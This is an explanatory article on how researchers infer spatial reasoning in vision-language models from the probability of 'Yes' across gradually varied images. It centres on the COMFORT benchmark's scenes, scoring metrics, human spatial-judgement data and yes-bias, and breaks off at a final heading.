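# Inferring how vision-language models represent space from their answer probabilities as images change gradually

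## What does it mean to infer spatial reasoning from answer probabilities?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Many questions people ask VLMs are about space, such as which mug is on the left or whether the dog is behind the sofa. A correct answer does not show what information the model used. Some researchers therefore alter an image in small steps, ask the same question at each step, and look at how the probability of the answer changes.

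A researcher could move a basketball in a circle around a car, taking a picture every ten degrees, to get 36 pictures that differ only in where the ball is. For each picture, the researcher would ask the model "Is the ball to the right of the car?" and plot the probability it gives to "Yes" against the ball's position. If the model is good at this task, the probability rises as the ball comes round to the right of the car and falls as it leaves. The series of pictures is called a stimulus sweep, and the plotted line is a probability curve. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, ran such sweeps on nine VLMs in a test called COMFORT.

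The question in that title is about what happens inside the model, but the curve records only the model's answer probabilities. Using the curve to answer the question requires some idea of how a VLM arrives at a probability, and of what "to the right of" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

### From the picture to the probability

A VLM usually consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. In the standard design, described in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The connector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model places the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the question's tokens. The visual tokens far outnumber the question's. In one design that *Interpreting DeepStack-Style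 Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, a single view 336 pixels across becomes 576 visual tokens, while the question about the ball has about ten tokens.

The details differ between models. In Qwen3-VL, a connector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token (Qwen, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The model also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters at more than one point.

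The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called its hidden state, partly through attention, which lets a token draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that visual tokens therefore cannot benefit from question text that comes after them. If the picture comes first, the hidden states at its positions are the same whether the question is about left, right or the colour of the car. The model must compute anything specific to "right of" at the positions of the question's tokens. Consistent with this, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that information about spatial relations moves from the visual tokens into the question's tokens in the middle layers, and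 from there passes to the last token.

The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of "Yes" is the value for that one token. A model set to choose the most probable token will print "Yes" whether its probability is 51% or 99%, so researchers read the probabilities as well as the printed word.

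Some of the probability goes to tokens that are neither "Yes" nor "No". Lee and colleagues remove these from the comparison by using the relative probability of Yes:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, *p* is 0.75. This is the height of the curve at one position of the ball.

### Right of the car, from whose point of view?

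In the question about the ball and the car, the ball is the referent (the object to locate) and the car is the relatum (the landmark). The answer also depends on the frame of reference, the coordinate system that determines what left, right, front and behind mean in the scene.

One of the scenes in Lee and colleagues shows how much depends on it. The camera sees a car from the side, with its nose toward the left of the picture. The ball lies on the far side of the car, and a woman in the scene faces right. In the egocentric frame, which takes the camera as the viewer, the ball is behind the car. In the addressee-centred frame, which takes the woman's point of view, the ball is to the left of the car, because the far side of the scene is on her left hand. In the intrinsic frame, which uses the car's own front, back and sides, the ball is to the right of the car. So "Is the ball to the right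 of the car?" deserves a "Yes" in one frame and a "No" in the other two. (There is also an absolute frame, which uses compass directions. Lee and colleagues leave it out because it causes little ambiguity.)

The deviation angle is the angle between the direction from the relatum to the referent and the direction that best fits the relation in the question, so a ball exactly to the right has a deviation angle of 0° for "right". In the scene above, the deviation angle for "right" is 0° in the car's frame, 90° in the camera's and 180° in the woman's. In a full sweep, a model using the car's frame would give its highest *p* with the ball on the far side, one using the camera's frame with the ball at the picture's right, and one using the woman's frame with the ball on the near side. The position of the peak is therefore evidence about which frame the model's answers follow.

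Objects with no front of their own, such as a second ball, raise a further problem. The viewer has to lend the object a front, and languages do this in different ways. Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, define three conventions, for which Lee and colleagues supply example languages:

| Convention | Front of the object | Back of the object | Left and right | Example |
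|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | the side away from the viewer | the side toward the viewer | same as the viewer's | Hausa |
| Reflected | the side toward the viewer | the side away from the viewer | same as the viewer's | English |
| Rotated | the side toward the viewer | the side away from the viewer | swapped | Tamil |

Languages are less closely tied to conventions than the table suggests. In a paper questionnaire, Beller and colleagues showed speakers of four languages bird's-eye sketches and had them choose among eight descriptions, such as "in front and to the left of". For objects without a front, placed ahead of the observer, US English speakers followed the reflected convention 63.6% of the time, the translated one 24.6% and the rotated one 1.5%. (Each figure comes from the items that could identify that convention, so they need not add up to 100.) Speakers of Mandarin Chinese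 and Tongan followed the translated convention most often, at 41.7% and 54.8%. A VLM that puts the far ball "in front" is thus consistent with about a quarter of the American answers, and a researcher who marks it wrong is judging it by the majority's convention.

Even with the frame and the convention settled, people accept a spatial term such as "right" over a range of positions, called its region of acceptability. One account in psychology, which Lee and colleagues adopt, is that people lay a mental template over the relatum, line it up with the frame of reference, and judge positions by how well they fit. Franklin, Henkel and Zangas (1995), in *Parsing surrounding space into regions*, measured such regions around the person's own body. Students sat inside a round curtained enclosure and pointed as far to one side as they could while still judging that they were pointing to the front,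 and did the same for the other directions. The front region was 124° wide, the back 110°, the right 92° and the left 91°. These add up to 417°, more than the 360° of a full circle, so the regions overlap, and a direction to the front-right can belong to both front and right.

These are regions around oneself, and regions around a car may well differ in size. Still, they give little support to any simple geometric scheme. Lee and colleagues accept a half-circle for each relation when they score answers, but they acknowledge that human regions are neither half-circles nor quadrants.

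### Why move the ball gradually?

A simpler test would put the ball exactly to the right, left, front and back of the car and count correct answers. Two imaginary models could both get full marks on this test even if one accepted "right" up to 80° on either side of the best example and the other only up to 10°. Both would answer "Yes" at 0° and "No" at the other three positions. But the first model's region for "right" would be much wider than the one Franklin and colleagues measured, and the second's would be very narrow. A sweep would reveal this difference because the curve shows where the answer changes.

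The curve also shows how sharply the answer changes. The probability may drop from near 1 to near 0 within a single ten-degree step, or decline gradually over a quarter of the circle. Because the regions people assign to spatial terms overlap, a gradual decline is closer to what one would expect from a model that had learned human usage, though the steepness also depends on how the softmax turns logits into probabilities.

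The probabilities should also change smoothly. A ten-degree shift in the ball's direction hardly alters the scene, so if a model tracks that direction, its probability should not jump from 0.8 to 0.3 and back between neighbouring images. If it does, something other than the direction is affecting the answer.

A sweep can also reveal a signal that doesn't show up in accuracy. VLMs tend to answer "Yes" whatever the image shows, which is called a yes-bias. In Lee and colleagues' tests on scenes with a car or a similar object, InstructBLIP-7B and GLaMM were both right 47.2% of the time when the question named the camera's viewpoint. A model that always answers "Yes" would get the same score, since 17 of the 36 positions count as inside the acceptable region. Lee and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities and compared the curves with a smooth reference curve that peaks at the best example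 of the relation. GLaMM's average distance from the reference curve was 0.23, while InstructBLIP's was 0.44, close to the 0.46 for random answers. GLaMM's probability of "Yes" rose and fell with the position of the ball, but presumably never fell far enough to change the answer to "No".

The last advantage is that answers to a varied set of questions can resolve ambiguity. In the scene with the woman, a question about "in front of" could not separate her frame from the car's. The car's nose points to the left of the picture, and under the reflected convention, the front of the car is also on the left for a woman who faces right. Beller and colleagues had the same difficulty with people, since a single answer often fits several frames. They estimated each group's strategy from a whole set of items, which works as long as the items are not all ambiguous in the same way. Even a complete sweep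 of "in front of" in this one scene leaves the two frames tied, which is a reason to sweep several relations with the car facing both ways when testing a VLM.

### Three claims that a curve might support

Suppose the curve for "right" is smooth, high at 0° and low at 180°, as one would hope. A researcher could draw at least three conclusions from it, each needing more evidence than the one before.

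The most modest claim is that the model's answers depend on the spatial property, here the direction of the ball from the car. A sweep is good evidence for this because it holds the rest of the scene fixed. It is not quite sufficient, though, because moving the ball around the car also changes the ball's position in the picture and perhaps its apparent size, and the answers could depend on one of those instead.

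A stronger conclusion is that the model encodes the direction, meaning that its hidden states carry that information. The probabilities partly support this, because the model computes them from the last hidden state, so two pictures that give different probabilities must also give different hidden states. But that difference might be only a stronger or weaker leaning toward "Yes", which wouldn't be enough to recover where the ball is. Lee and colleagues write that they are mainly interested in the spatial knowledge in the model's internal representations and less in its behaviour, but they measure output probabilities. Inferring that knowledge from the probabilities may be reasonable, but the curves alone do not establish it.

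Researchers usually test for encoding by examining the hidden states directly. They can train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier or regression, to read a property such as the ball's direction from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the hidden states contain that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that the result depends on the choice of probe and data as well as on the model. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use.

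To support the strongest of the three conclusions, that the encoding produces the answers, researchers have to intervene in the model. One method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers overwrite some of a model's hidden states during a run with those from a run on a different input and observe how the output changes. With the ball and the car, they would run the model on a picture with the ball on the right, then on a picture with the ball on the left, and then repeat the second run with hidden states from the first inserted at one layer. If the answer moves toward "Yes", the inserted states carried something that was enough to change it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with photographs and their mirror images in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*.

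Interventions can also mislead. A cruder kind involves blocking a route through the model, for instance by stopping the last token from drawing on the visual tokens, and checking whether the answer gets worse. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the route that a model normally used, it could still answer correctly by using another. Such an experiment can therefore show what the model is able to do when its usual route is blocked without showing what it normally does.

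The distinction between carrying information and using it also appears in philosophy. In 2023 Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a language model represents something: its internal states carry the information, the model uses that information for the task, and the states can misrepresent. *Language Models as Models of Language* matches each condition with a test. A successful probe supports the first. If performance drops when researchers remove the information, that supports the second. For the third, researchers shift the internal states toward the true value and check whether wrong answers become right.

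*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's condition about misrepresentation and objects to tying representation to a task, because claims tied to a task explain less. The objection matters for sweeps, which nearly always rest on one narrow task. If all three of Harding's conditions held for the ball and the car, they would show that the model represents the ball's direction when it answers yes-or-no questions about "right". It would take a separate experiment to find out whether the model relies on the same states when asked to describe the scene or plan a path around the car.

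## How is a gradual change in an image turned into a scored probability curve?

In COMFORT, Lee and colleagues build scenes in a 3D graphics program, ask yes-or-no questions about every picture, rescale the probabilities, and measure how far the resulting curve lies from an ideal one. Several of these steps involve choices that have a large effect on the scores. (The proceedings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, list Zhang as the first author in 2025, so other papers may cite the work of Lee and colleagues under that name.)

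### The scenes and the questions

Lee and colleagues made the pictures with the program Blender. Over 36 pictures, the referent circles the relatum at a constant distance, starting in front of it and advancing by 10° per picture. The camera looks down from high up, so the relatum hides little of the referent even when the referent is behind it.

The simpler of the two sets, COMFORT-BALL, has a red ball circling a blue one. A ball has no front, and the question always names the camera's viewpoint, so the only ambiguity is which convention to use for assigning the ball a front (translated, reflected or rotated). The scene has five variants, which differ in the colours, sizes and shapes of the objects, the camera position, and whether a distractor object is present. Testing four relations (left, right, front and behind) at 36 positions in each variant gives 5 × 4 × 36 = 720 test cases in English.

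In COMFORT-CAR, a basketball circles an object that has a front of its own. There are ten such objects: a horse, a car, a bench, a laptop, a rubber duck, a chair, a dog, a sofa, a bed and a bicycle. A woman stands in the scene as the addressee. For each picture and relation, Lee and colleagues ask the question in four ways:

| Viewpoint named | Question |
|---|---|
| None | Is the basketball to the right of the car? |
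| Camera | From the camera's viewpoint, is the basketball to the right of the car? |
| Addressee | From the woman's viewpoint, is the basketball to the right of the car? |
| Relatum | From the car's viewpoint, is the basketball to the right of the car? |

Each object can face left or right, which gives 20 combinations. Multiplied by five variants, four relations, 36 positions and four questions, they make 57,600 test cases in English, or 1,600 curves of 36 points each. (For the other languages, Lee and colleagues kept only the pictures with the ball exactly in front, behind, left or right, so those tests produce four points and not a full curve.)

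The woman always faces right. Her frame and the car's agree on "in front of" and "behind" when the car faces left, and on left and right when it faces right, so a full set of scenes separates the two frames on all four relations. Yet for the question with no viewpoint, the published errors for the two frames are identical on "in front of" and "behind" in all nine models. This would happen if the analysis included only scenes with the object facing left. The accuracies published with those errors also suggest that only one direction was included. Each is a multiple of 1/360, up to rounding, and ten objects in 36 positions make 360 pictures for each direction the object faces.

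Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models detect the objects. They asked about an object in the scene and about one that was absent, and computed an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. InstructBLIP-7B scored 0.667 on both sets, and they conclude that models of this family often report objects that are not there. But a model that answers "Yes" to every question would also score 0.667 on a balanced set, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The score may therefore reflect a bias toward answering "Yes" rather than a failure to detect the ball.

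### From 36 probabilities to one error

Lee and colleagues compute *p*, the relative probability of Yes, for every picture. To measure accuracy, they use *p* directly, counting an answer as correct if *p* is above 0.5 when the referent is inside the acceptable region, or at most 0.5 when it is outside.

For the shape of the curve, they first rescale *p*. Because of the yes-bias, a model's values might all lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and a curve confined to that range would be far from any reference that runs from 0 to 1. Min-max normalisation stretches the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

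$$\widehat{p}_i = \frac{p_i - m}{M - m}$$

Here *m* is the lowest value of *p* and *M* is the highest. In the example, *m* is 0.6 and *M* is 0.9, so a *p* of 0.75 becomes 0.5.

They then compare the normalised curve with two reference curves, both functions of the deviation angle θ. The hemisphere reference is 1 inside the half-circle around the best example of the relation and 0 elsewhere:

$$\lambda^{\text{hemi}}(\theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } -90^\circ < \theta < 90^\circ \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

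The cosine reference declines gradually:

$$\lambda^{\cos}(\theta) = \frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2}$$

It is 1 at 0°, 0.75 at 60°, 0.5 at 90°, 0.25 at 120° and 0 at 180°.

The region parsing error is the root mean square distance between the normalised curve and a reference. One takes the difference at each of the *n* positions, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\widehat{p}_i - \lambda(\theta_i)\right)^2}$$

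A perfect match has an error of 0. Lee and colleagues report the errors multiplied by 100, so an error of 0.233 appears as 23.3.

Lee and colleagues use the same measure to identify a model's frame of reference. They compare each curve with several copies of the reference curve, each peaking where one of the frames places the best example, and find the copy with the lowest error. For the conventions in COMFORT-BALL, they compute the error for each relation in the viewer's own direction and in the reverse direction. They then score the reflected convention by averaging the reversed errors for front and behind with the unreversed errors for left and right.

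To interpret these errors, it helps to know what a model would score if its curve had the perfect cosine shape but peaked in the wrong place. If the peak is off by an angle φ, the difference from the reference at each position is sin(φ/2) · sin(θ − φ/2). The square of the second sine averages 1/2 over the circle, so the error is

$$\varepsilon^{\cos} = \frac{\sin(\varphi/2)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The error is 0.5 for a peak 90° away and 0.707 for a peak on the opposite side. An error near 0.5 against the car's frame could therefore come from a model that follows the camera's frame perfectly or from one with no sense of direction.

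### Three artificial responders

An error value is easier to interpret when compared with those of invented responders whose answers are known in advance. A responder that always gives "Yes" a value of 1 differs from the cosine reference by (1 − cos θ)/2, and the square of that difference is (1 − 2 cos θ + cos² θ)/4. Over 36 evenly spaced positions, cos θ averages 0 and cos² θ averages 1/2, so the mean square is (1 + 1/2)/4 = 0.375. The error is √0.375 ≈ 0.612, which matches the figure Lee and colleagues give for this baseline.

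A responder that gives 0.5 for every picture also ignores the ball's position. Its difference from the reference is −(cos θ)/2, so the mean square is 1/8 and the error is √0.125 = 0.354. This is lower than the 0.463 that Lee and colleagues report for random answers, because a constant 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the reference. A model with an error of 0.40 would therefore do better than random answers but worse than a constant 0.5.

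The last responder makes no mistakes. It gives 1 at the 17 positions inside the half-circle, from −80° to 80°, and 0 at the other 19. Its squared differences from the cosine reference add up as follows:

- 0.785 for the 17 positions inside the half-circle;
- 0.500 for the two positions at −90° and 90°, where the reference is 0.5;
- 0.785 for the 17 positions farther round.

The total is 2.070. Dividing by 36 gives 0.0575, and the square root is 0.240.

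A responder with 100% accuracy still has an error of 0.240 because its answers change abruptly where the reference changes gradually. A responder whose curve has the perfect cosine shape but is shifted by 40° has about the same error (0.242), according to the formula for a misplaced peak. That responder would wrongly accept four positions on one side and wrongly reject four on the other, for an accuracy of 78%. A low cosine error therefore requires graded answers as well as correct ones, and a high error alone doesn't show which of the two a model lacks.

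The hemisphere error is instead 0 for the flawless all-or-nothing responder and 0.240 for one that follows the cosine exactly. No curve can score 0 on both errors, which is a good reason to report both alongside accuracy, as Lee and colleagues do.

### Which probabilities does the normalisation compare?

Two of these responders give the same *p* for every picture, so the minimum of *p* equals its maximum and the normalisation formula becomes 0/0. Their errors of 0.612 and 0.354 apply if the constant values of 1 and 0.5 enter the error formula unchanged.

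The error reported for the always-"Yes" baseline suggests that something else happened in practice. Against the hemisphere reference, a curve of all 1s is wrong at 19 of 36 positions, so its error should be √(19/36) = 0.726. Lee and colleagues report 0.687, which is √(17/36). A curve of all 0s would have this error, since it is wrong at the 17 accepted positions. The numerator is 0 everywhere, so a program could easily produce such a curve if it adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

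The program may instead have counted −90° and 90° as acceptable, which would leave 17 positions outside the region. But the accuracy in the same row is 47.2%, or 17/36, so accuracy at least follows the published definition. The cosine error does not help explain the discrepancy because it is 0.612 for both all 1s and all 0s. The discrepancy affects only a baseline and does not change the ranking of the models, but it shows how the normalisation can turn a constant "Yes" into a constant "No".

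For real models, the source of the minimum and maximum matters more. Lee and colleagues normalise "across all image-prompt pairs". Read literally, this means one minimum and one maximum for a model's whole test set. It could also mean all the pairs in a single sweep, which would stretch each curve separately to fill the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model's *p* runs from 0.60 to 0.95 in the sweep for "right" but only from 0.80 to 0.82 in the sweep for "in front of", and both curves have a perfect cosine shape. Normalising each sweep separately gives both an error of 0, because the error then measures only shape. If the two sweeps share a minimum and maximum, "right" still has an error of 0, but the normalised curve for "in front of" runs only from 0.57 to 0.63 and has an error of 0.348, almost that of a flat line. The error then also depends on how strongly the model responds to one relation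 compared with the others. The published definition allows both readings, so a low error alone is not evidence of a large change in probability.

### Measures of smoothness and consistency

A model could have a low error against a reference and still answer erratically, so Lee and colleagues add four measures of robustness and consistency. All four use the normalised probabilities, and lower values are better.

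The standard deviation σ measures whether irrelevant changes affect the answer. At each deviation angle, one takes the standard deviation σ(θ) of the normalised probability across the scene variants, and then averages over the angles:

$$\sigma = \operatorname{avg}_{\theta}\, \sigma(\theta)$$

If a model gives the same probability whether the ball is red or green, and with or without a distractor, σ is 0.

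Prediction noise η measures jaggedness. Lee and colleagues pass the curve through a Butterworth low-pass filter, a standard way to remove rapid fluctuations from a signal and keep the slow ones. They then compute the root mean square distance between the original curve and the smoothed one:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\widehat{p}_i - \mathrm{LPF}(\widehat{p}_i)\right)^2}$$

The result depends on the filter's cutoff between rapid and slow changes. This method also counts a sharp edge as noise because the filter rounds it off, so a model with perfect all-or-nothing responses would lose points here too.

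Symmetry consistency compares positions at equal angles on either side of the best example. If the ball is 30° to one side of "front", a model should be as willing to say "in front of" as when the ball is 30° to the other side:

$$c^{\text{sym}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\widehat{p}_i - \widehat{p}_j\right)^2} \quad \text{with } \theta_i = -\theta_j$$

The positions at 0° and 180° have no partner, which leaves 17 pairs among the 36 pictures, so the sum is multiplied by 1/17. The comparison is more demanding for some relations than for others. In the camera's frame, the two pictures in a pair for "in front of" are roughly mirror images, while for "right" the ball is nearer the camera in one picture than in the other, so its apparent size and its height in the picture also differ.

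Opposite consistency compares the answers to opposite questions. The probability of accepting "left" should equal the probability of rejecting "right", so the two normalised probabilities should add up to 1:

$$c^{\text{opp}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\widehat{p}_i^{\,r} + \widehat{p}_i^{\,\text{opp}(r)} - 1\right)^2}$$

Here *r* is a relation and opp(*r*) is its opposite. Both probabilities must be for the same ball position. If they came from the picture at 0° for "left" and the picture at 0° for "right", an ideal model would accept both and fail the test.

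A model can do well on some of these measures by ignoring the picture. A model that always answers "Yes" gets a perfect 0 for standard deviation, noise and symmetry, but the worst possible value, 1, for opposite consistency. A low σ or η is therefore a good sign only if the model's region parsing error is also low.

In Lee and colleagues' table of results, the rows for the models seem to list the four measures in a different order from the column headings, while the rows for the baselines follow the headings. Lee and colleagues write that GPT-4o's opposite consistency is not significantly better than that of random answers, which is 0.442. But GPT-4o's value for COMFORT-BALL under that heading is 0.142, which is much better. Its value under the heading for noise is 0.431, which would fit the remark. Another model, mBLIP, has a value of 0.541 under noise, twice that of random answers, which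 is hard to believe for a curve from gradually changing pictures.

### Do the reference curves resemble human judgements?

Whether graded answers should score higher depends on how people use spatial words. Lee and colleagues attribute the half-circle to a 1997 paper by Carlson-Radvansky and Logan on how people construct spatial templates. They describe both references as analytical and acknowledge that the curves may miss biases in human cognition, that real regions may differ in size from one relation to another, and that the angles vary between individuals and cultures.

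Ratings of spatial terms support the idea of a gradual decline. Logan and Sadler proposed in 1996 that each preposition has its own template. According to *Grounding Language in Perception*, such a template gives how appropriate a term like "above" is for each position in a seven-by-seven grid around a reference point. A position can therefore be a better or worse example of "above", which an all-or-nothing reference cannot express.

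Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding spatial language in perception*, modelled how acceptability changes with position and tested the model in seven experiments. Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle, in *Modeling the Directionality of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, set out the calculation for "above". The model draws an arrow from every point of the relatum to the referent and gives more weight to arrows that start near the part of the relatum's top closest to being directly below the referent. It adds up the weighted arrows and measures the angle δ between their sum and the vertical. The rating is then

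$$\text{rating} = (\text{slope}\cdot\delta + \text{intercept}) \times \text{height}$$

The slope is zero or negative, so the part in brackets stays constant or falls in a straight line as the angle grows. The height term is close to 1 when the referent is well above the top of the relatum and close to 0 when it is well below. Kluth and colleagues fitted the model to Regier and Carlson's ratings for 337 positions above ten types of object. The typical error was less than 8% of the rating scale.

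These ratings are graded, but they don't follow the cosine. The cosine reference hardly falls at first, reaching 0.93 at 30°, and drops fastest around 90°, where it is 0.5. A straight line falls from the start, and the height term then lowers the rating toward 0 for positions below the top of the relatum. The comparison is imperfect because the ratings are for "above", and people may treat "right" differently. If the same pattern held for "right", a model could match human ratings closely and still be some distance from the cosine.

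The shape of the relatum also matters in Regier and Carlson's model. For a long object such as a bench, the direction depends on which part of the bench is closest to the ball. Lee and colleagues instead use one deviation angle from the relatum as a whole. A ball far to one side of the bench's middle can still be straight in front of one end, so people might accept "in front of" at a larger deviation angle for a bench than for a rubber duck, but the reference curve is the same for both.

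The regions that Franklin and colleagues measured can be compared more directly with the half-circle. Their students accepted "front" up to about 62° on either side of straight ahead and "right" up to about 46° on either side of the exact right. They excluded three of 41 students, many of whose boundaries lay well beyond a half-circle, which may have made the averages slightly narrower. One can invent responders that say "Yes" inside those regions and "No" outside them, and score them like the others. The table also includes a responder whose probability of "Yes" falls in a straight line from 1 at 0° to 0 at 90°, as a simple approximation of the pattern in the ratings of "above".

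| Responder | Cosine error | Hemisphere error |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cosine exactly | 0 | 0.240 |
| "Yes" within the half-circle only | 0.240 | 0 |
| "Yes" within the students' region for "front" | 0.294 | 0.333 |
| Straight line from 1 at 0° to 0 at 90° | 0.299 | 0.374 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| "Yes" within the students' region for "right" | 0.387 | 0.471 |
| Random answers, as reported by Lee and colleagues | 0.463 | 0.587 |
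| Always "Yes" | 0.612 | 0.726 |

A responder that accepts "right" exactly where the students did has a higher cosine error than one that answers 0.5 to everything. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the students were marking the outer limits of each region around their own bodies, and averaging the answers of many people with different limits would produce a more gradual curve. Still, the ranking in the table partly reflects how wide and how gradual each responder's region is, and people's regions are narrower than those in either reference.

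By the same standard, symmetry is easier to justify as a measure than opposite consistency. Franklin and colleagues found no significant difference between the limits of the students' regions on the two sides of any direction, so it is reasonable to expect symmetry from a model. But the students' right region ran from 43° to 135°, measured clockwise from straight ahead, and their left region from 226° to 317°, which leaves 18 of the 36 directions in a sweep in neither region. A responder with these regions would reject both "left" and "right" at those 18 positions, for an opposite consistency of √(18/36) = 0.707, much worse than the 0.442 for random answers. For front and behind, it would be 0.577. People can sensibly say that a ball straight ahead is neither to the left nor to the right, but the formula treats this as a contradiction unless the probabilities at such positions are near 0.5.

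## What does the probability of "Yes" measure inside the model?

COMFORT calculates every score from *p*, the relative probability of Yes. Tracing *p* back to the hidden state that produces it shows how much of that state a probability curve can reflect.

### One direction in the last layer

The softmax's sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one computes *p*. Writing *z* for a logit and *d* for the logit difference,

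$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} \quad \text{with } d = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A logit difference of 0 gives a *p* of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. *RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for yes-or-no questions about pictures.

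A language model has an output vector *w* for every token in its vocabulary, and each logit is the dot product of one such vector with *h*, the last token's final hidden state. The logit difference is therefore

$$d = w_{\text{Yes}} \cdot h - w_{\text{No}} \cdot h = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

Geometrically, *d* is the projection of *h* onto the direction from the output vector for "No" to the one for "Yes", multiplied by the distance between the two vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *h* consists of 3,584 numbers, and a probability curve reflects its movement along only one direction in that space. If moving the ball shifts *h* at right angles to this direction, the curve stays flat, however large the shift.

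Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information about an image reaches a model's logits. They showed three VLMs pictures of three to ten simple objects and asked whether a certain object, such as a yellow sphere, was there. They trained small neural networks to recover facts about the picture from the model's hidden states or from its logits. The networks correctly identified the object's cell in a three-by-three grid 23% to 32% of the time, depending on the model, when they used hidden states from the best layer. Their accuracy fell to 11%, which is chance, when they used only the logits for "Yes" and "No".

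These two logits carried no information about the sphere's position, as expected, because the answer to whether a sphere is present should be the same wherever it is. In a sweep about "right", position should affect the answer, so the logits can carry some information about it. But the hidden state may still contain information that the question does not ask about and the curve does not show. Image quality also affected the two logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues added noise to the pictures, the models shifted toward "No", so a change in *d* need not come from a change in the scene.

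### A perfect ordering that always comes out as "Yes"

Suppose a model's logit difference depends on the deviation angle like this:

$$d(\theta) = 3 + 2\cos\theta$$

The cosine term is the spatial signal, and the 3 is a constant bias toward "Yes". The table shows how *p* changes and how min-max normalisation affects each quantity.

| Deviation angle | *d* | *p* | Normalised *p* | Normalised *d* |
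|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 4 | 0.982 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 3 | 0.953 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 120° | 2 | 0.881 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |

Since *p* never falls below 0.73, the model answers "Yes" at all 36 positions, which gives an accuracy of 47.2%. Yet *p* is higher whenever the ball is closer to the best example of "right".

Normalising *p* recovers the ranking but distorts the shape. The slope of the logistic function is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.007 at 0° and 0.20 at 180°, so the same small change in the hidden state moves *p* about 30 times as much at 180° as at 0°. The normalised *p* stays near 1 over most of the front half and is still 0.84 at 90°, where the cosine reference is 0.5. Its region parsing error over the 36 positions is 0.217, compared with 0 for the normalised logit difference, which matches the reference exactly.

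Without the constant, *d* would be 2 cos θ, and normalising *p* would give an error of only 0.034. The yes-bias alone raises it to 0.217, although Lee and colleagues introduced the normalisation to deal with that bias. Min-max normalisation removes a constant added to the quantity being normalised. Here the constant is added to *d*, inside the logistic function, so removing it requires normalising *d* rather than *p*.

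*d* isn't the right scale for every purpose. For comparing a model with the share of people who accept "right" at each position, *p* is the natural choice because it is also a proportion. The logit scale also magnifies differences that hardly affect behaviour. A rise in *d* from 8 to 12 is twice the change across the front half of the example's sweep, but it changes *p* by less than 0.001. For questions about the hidden state, *d* is better because it is a linear function of *h*. It is probably safest to publish *d* without normalising it and to give *p* for accuracy. Readers can convert between the two with *d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), but they can't undo a min-max normalisation without knowing the minimum and maximum.

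A real model's constant may be positive or negative. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favour "Yes" even when the correct answer is "No". Among models tested on text alone, *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate leaning toward "No" on yes-or-no datasets, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings in both directions, depending on the model. Why VLMs favour "Yes" is still unclear. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) criticises earlier work for offering little more than tentative references to unbalanced training data.

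Several factors can contribute to a "Yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of the verdict on the proposition, the word "yes" and the position of that option in the prompt. In tests of ten frontier models on moral dilemmas, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer rather than the verdict. The constant of 3 in the example could likewise reflect either a lenient threshold for what counts as "right" or a bias toward the word "Yes".

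Changing what the answers stand for can separate some of these components. Zeng and colleagues offer "A. yes" and "B. no" and then swap the letters. Suppose the logit difference in favour of yes is *s* + *b* before the swap and *s* − *b* after it, where *s* is the tendency to accept the relation and *b* is the bias toward the letter A or the first option. The average of the two is *s*. This works for logit differences but not for *p*, and only if the bias is an added constant.

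### Probabilities and prompted judgements

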